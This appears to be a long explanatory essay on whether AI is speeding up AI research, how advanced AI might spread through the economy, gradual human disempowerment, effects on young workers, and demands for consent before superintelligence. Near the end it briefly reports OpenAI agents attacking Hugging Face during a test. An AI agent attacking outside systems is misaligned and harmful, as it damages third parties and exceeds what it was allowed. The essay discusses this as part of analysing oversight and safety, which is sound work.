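METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the old rate of progress was 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI accounts for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Other factors probably played a larger part when the acceleration began in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration.

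Training computation is not the only kind that matters, because researchers also need computation for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computation. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45. Suppose AI doubles the researchers' productivity and the company doubles their computation:

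- The extra labour multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46.
- The extra computation multiplies it by 2^0.45, or 1.37.
- Together they double it.

On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of this gain. If METR's 80% combines both effects, AI's share is 55% of 80%, or 44%.

This calculation shows how much Anthropic had reason to expand its experiments, but doesn't establish how much it did. If extra chips were scarce or expensive, the company may have expanded them by less, and AI would deserve more of the credit. Someone could also credit AI with the whole gain, since it gave the company a reason to buy the chips. But separating AI's contribution from that of the chips matters for policy. If Tadepalli is right, a limit on research computation would remove much of the speed-up, whereas a feedback loop that needed only better software would continue on the same chips.

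Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asks how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress. Cotra did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted parts. In simplified form, the calculation is:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training computation. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, for a total of two.
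2. To reach a total of four while computation still contributes one, software must contribute three. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times the old rate, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
3. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour. A two- to threefold gain therefore needs four to nine times as much effective labour.
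4. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough figure for today is tenfold.

The answer depends heavily on the third step. Forethought derived an exponent of 0.78 for labour from interviews. With that exponent, a two- to threefold gain in software progress would need only 2.4 to 4.1 times as much labour.

Anthropic employees informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up, close to Cotra's figure. But people judge their own speed-up badly. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster. METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

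METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but it had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part. It also could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. METR (2026) thinks AI probably speeds programmers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

Another estimate is based on the amount of code written. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. For example, if code and other work contribute equally to research and people divide their time as before, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful if AI writes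 longer programs or makes it easy to write code that nobody needs. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

### What agents do inside the companies

Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so rating errors could affect both the 26% figure and the apparent increase.

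OpenAI measures how often agents succeed, without human help, at tasks its researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November. Success varied widely by kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code for running models.

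OpenAI's earlier September report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), shows that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning was still a tiny share of what agents wrote.

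OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out cases where the outcome was unclear. Researchers also choose what to delegate, so the success rate understates the improvement if they give agents harder work as the agents improve, and overstates it if they learn to avoid tasks at which agents fail.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes automating research tasks from speeding up progress. For example, if Claude had instantly finished the work in Anthropic's 26% figure while everything else took as long as before, research would have gone 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), well short of a doubling. Claude can also speed up work that people lead, which this calculation leaves out.

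AI did relieve a bottleneck in technical support at OpenAI. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers who had trouble with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over much of the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding sessions so that it could improve other systems. The number of experiments per researcher also reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power grew a lot over the same period, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

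### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cotra warns that the acceleration could compound very quickly, since better AI would speed up researchers further. Naively extrapolated, the trend would lead to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although its analysis of bottlenecks is redacted.

Before METR published its assessment, Naam (2026) reached a very different conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculating that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplest model, the feedback sustains itself if each gain leads to a further gain at least as large. If the feedback is five times too weak, a gain of 1 leads to another 0.2, then 0.04, and so on, for a total of 1.25. If it is ten times too weak, the total is 1.11.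 AI would then add 11% to 25% to the gains that people and new chips produce, but progress would still depend on adding more of both.

Naam and Cotra agree that ideas get harder to find and that a company needs ever more research effort to keep up its pace. They disagree about how fast AI can supply that effort. METR's results weaken Naam's claim that there are no signs of runaway acceleration. They don't refute his calculation, because a company can double its rate of progress once and still have feedback too weak to raise it again. Naam calls for better data and points out that forecasters have often underestimated AI.

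The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found in November that the cost of each unit of progress was rising. Suppose a company spends $1 billion to gain ten points on an index one year and $3 billion to gain twenty the next. Its progress has doubled, but each point costs $150 million instead of $100 million. If that continues, the company will need ever larger budgets to go faster. A rising cost alone doesn't rule out an explosion, because the growth model already assumes that ideas get harder to find. The rise matters more if most of the money pays for extra chips, since a software explosion would have to continue without them.

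OpenAI's research inputs are growing fast. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher's use of agents rose from a little over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 a day in October. The October rate is $600,000 a year per researcher, assuming 250 working days.

Nathan Lambert expects steady gains rather than an explosion. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that models already help improve their successors, but argues that friction reduces the gain in each round. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. Lambert thinks that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. When he was a doctoral student, enthusiasts expected automated searches for better network designs to transform the field, but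 these searches never changed his job.

Lambert also doubts that people can direct very large numbers of agents. A researcher may gain a lot from three or four, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day, and he expects AI managers to have the same problem. He also expects company leaders to keep deciding who gets billions of dollars' worth of computation. This may slow a company less than he thinks, because leaders who see agents using chips well have a reason to give them more. His doubts about judgement fit OpenAI's figures better, since agents there still do little high-level planning.

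The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in November that AI research will follow the same path as mathematics, where AI systems were settling famous open problems two years after AlphaProof's olympiad result. A proof checker can verify a proof quickly and with little computing power, so the comparison works best for AI research that also has a quick and reliable test, such as making a program run faster. It works less well for choosing a new training method, because an idea that helps a small model may fail on a large one, and finding out can take weeks and a great many chips.

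### Telling a one-off speed-up from a self-sustaining loop

One year of faster progress is consistent with several futures. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and rose by 20 in the past year. The rate may have jumped to 20 and stayed there. It may have climbed steadily from 10 to 30 during the year and still be climbing. Or it may have jumped to 30 and then fallen back to 10.

| What happened to the rate | Points in first six months | Points in first year | Points in second year |
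|---|---|---|---|
| Jumped once and stayed there | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Has climbed steadily and still is | 7.5 | 20 | 40 |
| Jumped and then faded | 12.5 | 20 | 10 |

All three give the same average speed-up over the first year, so METR's 1.9 can't distinguish them, but the second year's speed-up would. Epoch AI compares capability data with curves of these kinds, including a straight line, a line with a single bend, and several curves that keep getting steeper. Only a few models have been released since the bend, so small errors in their scores can change which curve fits best.

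Even a rate of progress that keeps rising would not prove that the loop sustains itself, because the company may be adding chips and staff. The most useful figure would be the time each doubling of software efficiency takes, corrected for growth in both. If doubling times got shorter on a fixed stock of chips, that would suggest a self-sustaining loop. If they got longer, AI might still be helping, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

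A company could test whether AI is speeding up its research by giving some teams a fixed amount of computation while they switched to each new model. If those teams made faster progress with every model, the gain would not depend on extra chips. The trial would have to run for several generations of models, since a gain from one new model could be a one-off.

It would also help to know how often people still have to step in. Steps that wait for people limit the overall speed (Amdahl's law), so we can't tell much about the eventual pace from a rising share of automated work unless the company also reports how long the remaining human work takes.

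Anthropic and OpenAI could calculate most of these figures now. OpenAI says companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. It reports agent use, success rates and the number of experiments, but not how much faster software improves when computation stays the same.

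## How advanced AI would enter the economy and institutions

A company can build a very capable AI system without changing much outside the company. Customers still have to buy the system, employers have to reorganise work around it, and courts have to decide who pays for its mistakes. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life. Some researchers expect AI's diffusion to take decades and leave people in charge. Others think AI could become so cheap or so capable that people lose their place in the economy, and then their control over governments.

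### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict slow change in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect very large effects, but over decades. They divide the process into four stages, which Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, illustrates with programming:

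1. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model.
2. Companies turn it into a product, such as a coding agent.
3. Early adopters learn how to use the product. Many programmers began by letting AI write code from casual instructions, then found that serious software needs more careful methods.
4. Firms, professions and laws adapt. If AI can write reliable programs for each team, for instance, companies might stop buying standard software and make their own.

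Narayanan thinks the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software. His main precedent is the electrification of factories. Older factories had one large steam engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners who only replaced the engine with electric power gained little. They gained much more when they delivered power wherever they needed it and rearranged the factory around the assembly line. This change also required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring workers, and took about 40 years.

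Unreliability also slows the adoption of AI. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks. If it always succeeds on the same 70%, a company can hand those over without checking the results, but if it fails unpredictably on 30% of every kind of task, someone has to check everything. Narayanan's team found that the accuracy of leading models rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

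Narayanan compares future office workers to crane operators. The machine does the heavy lifting, while a person controls it and is responsible for the result. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), he and Kapoor add that many limits on AI's power are outside the AI system, and should be. For example, a law requiring a doctor's signature on prescriptions limits an AI system however capable it is. But a government can repeal such a law, so Narayanan and Kapoor are recommending these limits as much as predicting them.

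The factory precedent may exaggerate the delay, because factory owners had to rebuild what they already had, whereas a new company can organise itself around AI from the start and take customers from older ones. Other delays are harder to avoid. A company that designs drugs faster still has to run clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. Narayanan accepts that recursive self-improvement could break the historical pattern, but doubts that any laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work.

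### Cognitive industrialisation

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. The table shows how their example, a job that costs $1 billion today, changes with that rate. The fastest rate is one estimate of how quickly the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen since 2023. That estimate includes the effect of price competition, which cannot keep lowering prices forever.

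| Years from now | Cost falls 2-fold a year | Cost falls 4-fold a year | Cost falls 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250 million | $62.5 million | $5.9 million |
| 4 | $62.5 million | $3.9 million | $35,000 |
| 6 | $15.6 million | $244,000 | $207 |
| 8 | $3.9 million | $15,300 | $1.23 |
| 10 | $977,000 | $954 | under 1 cent |

At the fourfold rate, a small business could afford in eight years, and many households in ten, a project that only a government or a very large company can afford today. Genewein and colleagues mention the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They expect such work to become a *commodity*, a standard product that customers can buy from interchangeable suppliers. They call the result *cognitive industrialisation*, by analogy with what machines did to manual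 work.

Falling prices can change a job quickly even if AI gets no more capable. Suppose a person charges $40 for a report that AI can produce with $500 of computation. The employer has no reason to use AI. The AI report costs $125 after one year and $31 after two, so the employer switches, and after four years it costs about $2.

Cognitive industrialisation is compatible with slow adoption, because cheap cognitive work doesn't by itself reorganise a hospital or change a law. Genewein and colleagues don't forecast its effect on jobs, because that depends on which tasks still need people. Those tasks would slow the rest of the work, giving companies a stronger reason to automate them.

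### Bottlenecks and explosive growth

Economists who study *explosive growth* often define it as world output growing by about 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. Output would then double every 2.6 years, compared with every 23 years at 3% growth. The number of human workers can't grow that fast, but the number of machines might if they could do every job, including building more machines. An economy could then spend part of its output on more machine workers.

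Whether growth explodes depends on the tasks left to people. Suppose a contract costs $100, with $80 going to drafting and $20 to negotiation that only people can do. AI then cuts the cost of drafting by 99%, to 80 cents. The contract now costs $20.80, and 96% of that pays for negotiation. Customers can buy 4.8 times as many contracts with the same money if there are enough negotiators. But making AI another hundred times cheaper would save less than a dollar per contract, so further growth would need more negotiators or faster ones. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2017 that such essential tasks can keep growth moderate even as automation continues.

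The negotiators may earn much more in the meantime, because more contracts mean more demand for their work. If AI later learns to negotiate for $1 a contract, few customers will pay a person $20. Negotiation will then stop being a bottleneck, the high wage will disappear, and income will go mainly to whoever owns the machines.

In a well-known sceptical estimate from 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu judged that within ten years AI would profitably take over or assist with tasks worth about 4.6% of the economy and cut their cost by about 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade. He relied on a 2023 estimate of which tasks AI could do, and AI now does much more. But the method gives modest results even with much larger inputs. If AI halved the cost of 40% of the economy's tasks over a decade, the gain would be 20%, or about 1.8% a year. Explosive growth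 would require AI to take over nearly all tasks, including physical work, or customers to switch to products that need little human labour.

### Gradual disempowerment

Economic models usually leave out politics. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because economies and states need people to work, pay taxes and staff the police and army. This need gives even a ruler who cares nothing for the population a reason to keep it fed and educated. AI could remove the need and weaken people's deliberate influence, even if no AI system rebels or plans to take power.

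Strikes would have less effect if AI did most of the work. If people do all the work, a strike by half of them stops half of production. If AI does 95% of the work, the same strike stops 2.5%. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less, and Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have the same effect. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might obey it. AI could also draft and interpret laws that grow too complicated for anyone to understand without help.

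Competition would make these changes hard to resist. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to a faster one, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. Some remedies would only move the problem. If the state taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, people would depend for money on a state that no longer depended on them.

The milder outcome is *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay rich but make fewer and fewer of the decisions. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can't meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise while people do the remaining tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that people are safe from disempowerment.

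Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since they keep a good deal of political power without working. But they live among workers and soldiers whose cooperation the state still needs. Norway is a better counterexample. It remained a democracy after finding oil, probably because its institutions were already strong. This suggests that countries can protect themselves if they prepare early.

Other critics question the assumptions behind accounts of gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi deny that human-level AI would lead to a bureaucracy with no people in it. If they are right, officials would keep some of the discretion that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

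### Who earns, who decides and who is responsible

Suppose an AI system wrongly refuses someone a disability payment. If AI is a normal technology, an official has approved the decision and can explain it, and the claimant can appeal to a person. In a gradually disempowered society, an official may still sign off on the decision, but they approve thousands a day without understanding them. If the claimant appeals, the judge uses AI to interpret a law that AI drafted. The claimant can vote against the government, but the politicians who replace it rely on the same systems.

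The table sets out what each account implies for people.

| Account | Work | Income | Political power | Legal responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal technology | Setting goals, controlling AI, checking results | Mainly wages | Stays with people and institutions | People and firms that use AI |
| Cognitive industrialisation | Tasks AI can't do well or cheaply | Lower pay where AI competes, perhaps higher pay elsewhere | No specific forecast | No specific forecast |
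| Explosive growth | Bottleneck tasks, then little or none | Wages, then mainly ownership | Usually outside the models | Usually outside the models |
| Gradual disempowerment | Little that the economy needs | Ownership or state support, if they last | Elections survive but decide little | People in name, though few can follow the law |

### What happened to software engineers

Programming is the best early test because AI is good at it, programmers adopted AI quickly, and few regulations limited its use. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. It compared changes at firms that adopted AI with changes over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted it. For example, if code output rose 40% at the adopting firms and 10% at the others, the estimated effect of AI would be about 30 percentage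 points.

Coding agents raised the number of lines of code by 30% and the number of code submissions by 23%, but Chen and Stratton found only a small increase, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the number of tasks that engineers completed and put into use. Their data rule out an increase of more than 12%. As far as they could estimate, the tasks had not become longer either. Code review had become the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more submissions needed revision.

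The study found no significant effect on jobs. Its results rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total employment, but engineering employment could have fallen by as much as 13.8%. The comparison between firms with and without agents would also miss a change that affected all firms alike. For example, firms without agents might have cut hiring because they expected to adopt them soon.

*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) explains the gap between code and output by dividing an engineer's job into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it to customers. Narayanan estimates that writing code was only about a third of the work. If AI made that third instant, 67 engineers could do what 100 did before. Whether a firm then dismisses the other 33 depends on how much more software its customers want. In the past, cheaper programming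 has led to far more software.

Company announcements are gloomier, but they are unreliable evidence. Snap's chief executive cited AI when the company cut about 1,000 jobs in April 2026, and said AI wrote 65% of its new code. But Snap had also lost money every year since 2017, and an activist investor was demanding savings. New York State asks employers to tick a box on mass-layoff notices if AI played a part. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Employers fill in these notices themselves, so the true number could be higher.

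The evidence that AI hasn't replaced software engineers is much stronger than the evidence that it won't. AI that reviewed code reliably would ease the bottleneck Chen and Stratton found. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better AI alone can't automate deciding and delivering, partly because someone has to be accountable for the product. That is a good reason to expect some human engineers to remain, though it doesn't show how many.

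### Young workers

The clearest warning sign is a relative fall in employment among people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest US payroll software company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, fell 16% relative to less exposed ones, after controlling for changes that affected whole firms. Experienced workers saw no such fall. Employers mainly employed fewer people and changed pay little. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces work instead of helping people do it.

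In the study's August 2026 revision, the gap on a simpler measure grew from about 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, according to the Chinese site Huxiu's *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (2026). If employment in both groups of occupations had started at 100 and the less exposed group had grown to 110, a 19% gap would put the exposed group at about 89, so the figure does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. The revision found no widespread job losses across the economy. It also gave reasons for caution about the cause: the gap shrinks after allowing for education, part of it began before generative AI was common, and it is larger in ADP's records than in some national surveys.

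Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US government's monthly household survey to study unemployment in the summer of 2026. They found no significant rise among recent graduates compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. A broader measure that included people who wanted a job but fell outside the usual definition of unemployment was nearly two percentage points higher, but it also showed no significant rise.

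Both findings can be true. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop isn't counted in the exposed occupation, but isn't unemployed either. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a similar split within software: US job listings rose 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, while young developers' employment fell 20%. Listings don't always lead to hires, and higher interest rates or earlier overhiring could also explain some of the fall in employment.

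Less junior hiring would be a problem even for the normal-technology account. Huxiu notes that AI is taking over the searches, first drafts and spreadsheets on which beginners learn judgement. Firms that stop training beginners will later have fewer people able to check AI's work, which is the job Narayanan expects most professionals to do. Kulveit and colleagues similarly predicted that firms and workers would stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace.

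Employers and researchers have some choice over whether AI replaces workers or helps them. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that too much AI research aims to replace workers and too little aims to make teams of people and AI more capable. The payroll data lend some support to this argument, since young workers fared worst in jobs where AI mainly replaced tasks.

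### Use, productivity and what to watch

Many people can use AI without using it for much of their work. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an early estimate that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which corresponds to a 25% gain during those hours. These estimates predate the spread of coding agents, so use is probably higher now.

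The evidence so far fits slow diffusion best, but it is weaker evidence against the other accounts, because they also allow for a long period in which most people keep their jobs and wages hold up. The share of national income that goes to workers would be more informative. In the US it has stayed near 60% for over a century, and a sustained fall as AI spread would suggest that people were losing economic power even if average incomes rose. Kulveit and colleagues would also track how many major company decisions AI makes and how much it spends without supervision. The most useful figure for the bottleneck argument is how long human review takes, because output can't rise much until that falls.

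### Human agency and a stable security order

The normal-technology account depends on institutions that can adapt. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say that existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), writing for RAND, a US research organisation, add an international condition in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. They argue that humanity will realise AI's benefits only if people keep meaningful agency as they live alongside AI, and if a global security order keeps rival powers stable enough to build the arrangements that protect that agency.

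The two conditions depend on each other. Requiring an official to approve every disability decision takes a government some time and money, but requiring an officer to approve every shot from an air-defence system could lose it a war to a rival whose system fires in seconds. It can safely require the officer's approval only if it has some assurance about what the rival will do. Citizens who have lost their influence over governments can't make them keep an agreement that provides this assurance.

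RAND's conditions don't specify how much agency is enough or what counts as stability, but they do mean that jobs and security can't be treated as separate problems. A country could protect its workers at home and still hand more decisions to AI each year because it feared falling behind abroad.

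## What need and consent should be shown first

Companies can usually sell a new product without showing that anyone needs it. But governments ask for more justification when a product exposes people to a danger they haven't chosen. In Britain, for example, nobody can use a new design of nuclear reactor until a minister decides that its benefits outweigh the harm its radiation could do to health.

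Some critics want a similar test for superhuman AI. A developer might have to show that the promised benefits require it, that it would have a defined role, that scientists agree it is safe, and that the public accepts it.

### Which steps in curing a disease need more intelligence

Amodei expects powerful AI to prevent most cancer deaths. Splitting the work into steps helps test a claim like that. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, a paper by the economist Jones (2025) presented at the National Bureau of Economic Research, outlines how scientists design a cancer drug, and the first column of the table follows that outline. The limits in the second column vary by type of cancer.

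| Step | What mainly limits it | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Find the mutation that drives the cancer | Data from tumours, and skill in interpreting them | Search the data for patterns |
| Work out the shape of the protein involved | Much less than before AlphaFold | Predict the shape (narrow AI) |
| Learn how the protein behaves in living cells | Laboratory experiments | Choose more informative experiments |
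| Find a compound that blocks it safely | Ideas and laboratory tests | Suggest and rank compounds |
| Test the drug in animals and people | Time, patients and money | Pick better candidates and design better trials |

AlphaFold made one important step in drug design far faster, but Jones cites it as a breakthrough that does little by itself to speed up the whole process.

More intelligence could still reduce the number of trials. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval, so a company has to test about ten to get one. If better predictions doubled the success rate, it would have to test only about five. But each trial would still take time. To find out whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's disease in healthy 60-year-olds, researchers have to wait years to see who becomes ill. They could finish sooner if they found an early sign that reliably predicts the disease,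 such as a substance in the blood, but confirming that the sign is reliable takes long-term data from patients.

A developer who says that a cure requires superhuman AI should name the step where people and narrow AI get stuck, and explain how more intelligence would get past it.

### Jones's model of research

Jones offers a way to estimate how much very intelligent AI would speed up a field. In the model, progress depends on a kind of average over all the tasks that research involves:

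rate of progress = c × (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

Here r is the output of each task, and c covers everything else, including how much scientists already know. The exponent θ (theta) measures how much weak tasks hold back the rest. If θ is 1, this is an ordinary average, and a large gain in one task can make up for low output in the others. If θ is −1, it is the *harmonic mean*, which depends mostly on the weakest tasks. For example, the harmonic mean of 1 and 1 is 1, and it stays below 2 however large one of the two numbers becomes.

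An earlier study that Jones co-wrote estimated θ at about −1 for the median of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The study measured differences between people, not machines, so the estimate may not apply to AI. Jones adds that computers have made statistical calculations enormously faster without a comparable speed-up in economics.

Suppose θ is −1 and a laboratory spends $200 on people and $100 on machines and materials, roughly the split in American research. If everything the $100 pays for became infinitely productive, research would speed up in two ways:

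1. Those tasks had caused a third of the delay. Without it, progress is 1.5 times as fast.
2. The laboratory can move the $100 to the tasks people do. They get 1.5 times as much money, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast again.

Together these make progress 2.25 times as fast. If AI could improve only half of the non-human tasks, because the rest need microscopes, buildings or chemicals, progress would be 1.44 times as fast (1.2 × 1.2).

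AI achieves much more when it also takes over tasks from people. With θ at −1, the upper limit is the square of the ratio of the total budget to the original spending on tasks AI can't do. If AI takes over 90% of the human tasks, $20 of the original $200 remains, and the limit is (300/20)², or 225. If it takes over 25%, the limit is (300/150)², or 4. The last column of the table assumes a hundredfold productivity gain instead of an infinite one, and that machines already do half of all research tasks.

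| Human research tasks AI takes over | Speed-up if machines are infinitely productive | Speed-up if machines are 100 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 4 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 9 | 6.8 |
| 90% | 225 | 59 |

These figures are on the high side because they are based on the assumption that laboratory equipment improves as much as software does. If $50 of the original spending went on equipment that AI can't improve, the limit in the last row would fall from 225 to 18. The figures also depend heavily on θ. If θ is −0.5, the squares become cubes and the limit of 225 becomes 3,375. All the figures describe only the initial speed-up, which fades if discoveries get harder to make.

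Jones concludes that the share of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. This is a reason not to rely on narrow AI alone, but it doesn't show a need for superintelligence. In the model, progress becomes about ten times as fast if AI takes over 80% of human research tasks and machines become ten times as productive. A machine that costs a tenth as much counts the same as one that does ten times the work, so cheaper AI of roughly human ability could be enough. Smaller gains would also be valuable. Growth of 1.8% a year makes people about 15 times richer in 150 years, while 2.6% makes them nearly 50 times richer.

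A supporter of superintelligence can answer that Jones assumes people can do every task, so the model leaves out discoveries that no human team could make. Such discoveries may well exist. The best evidence that a particular cure requires one would be that large groups of human-level AI systems had tried to find the cure and failed, and nobody can run that test until such systems exist.

### What the system would be for

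A developer should also be able to say what job a system would do, who would answer for its mistakes and what people would keep deciding. If a company wanted a superhuman system to develop cancer drugs, the system might propose compounds and order tests on cells. The company would pay for any harm, and regulators would decide when to test a drug on people. Patients would decide whether two more months of life are worth severe nausea, because even a system that could predict the nausea more accurately couldn't settle how much they should mind it.

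Putting a person in charge achieves little if that person can't check the work. A reviewer who gets 1,000 proposals in an eight-hour day has less than 29 seconds for each. The company could slip in proposals with known faults and count how many the reviewer catches. This would test whether the reviewer catches faults that specialists already understand, but a superhuman system might make mistakes that no specialist would recognise.

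Approving each use of a general system separately would not prevent every accident. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, not while working for a customer. If a system could do serious damage before its release, the developer would have to meet the conditions before training it. Aguirre asks for guarantees of safety and control before anyone develops the most capable systems, as well as before anyone uses them.

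### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known demand for consent is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and be able to control it, and "strong public buy-in". FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists early signatories as different as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Steve Bannon, a right-wing broadcaster. The AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatures.

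The release defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. This is a lower threshold than beating tens of thousands of coordinated experts, so the prohibition would apply to earlier systems.

Signatories disagree about whether the Statement amounts to a ban. One of them, writing in Asia Times, calls it a demand for a global ban, not a temporary pause. The AI researcher Stuart Russell says in the release that it is only a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. The text supports both readings, because it would stop development now and let it resume later. How much later would depend on what counts as "broad" and "strong" and on who decides, which the Statement leaves open.

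Scientific consensus is hard to measure because a large majority can hide a serious disagreement. Suppose 90% of specialists put the chance of disaster at 1% and the other 10% put it at 50%. Nine in ten agree that the risk is low, but the average estimate is 5.9%. Many specialists also work for the companies that would build the system. The consensus condition would be harder to manipulate if specialists had to say in advance what evidence would change their minds.

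### What polls have found

FLI published a poll with the Statement. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read that superhuman AI would greatly exceed the best human performance on nearly all cognitive tasks, that supporters expect enormous benefits, and that critics warn of extreme risks. They also read that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Of those interviewed, 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% wanted confirmation first that people could control it and make it safe. Only 16% would let companies develop it through normal business processes or faster.

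Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), claimed that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. According to FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 5% of respondents wanted development "as quickly as possible". The other 95% include people who were unsure or would leave the matter to business, so Tegmark's figure overstates the opposition. Aguirre said that the developers had never asked humanity for permission and that FLI had, but FLI's poll covered only Americans.

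Most other polls ask about AI in general. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, questioned 2,140 randomly chosen US adults in late September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% said too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. The Associated Press's story, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), gives 27% for "about right".

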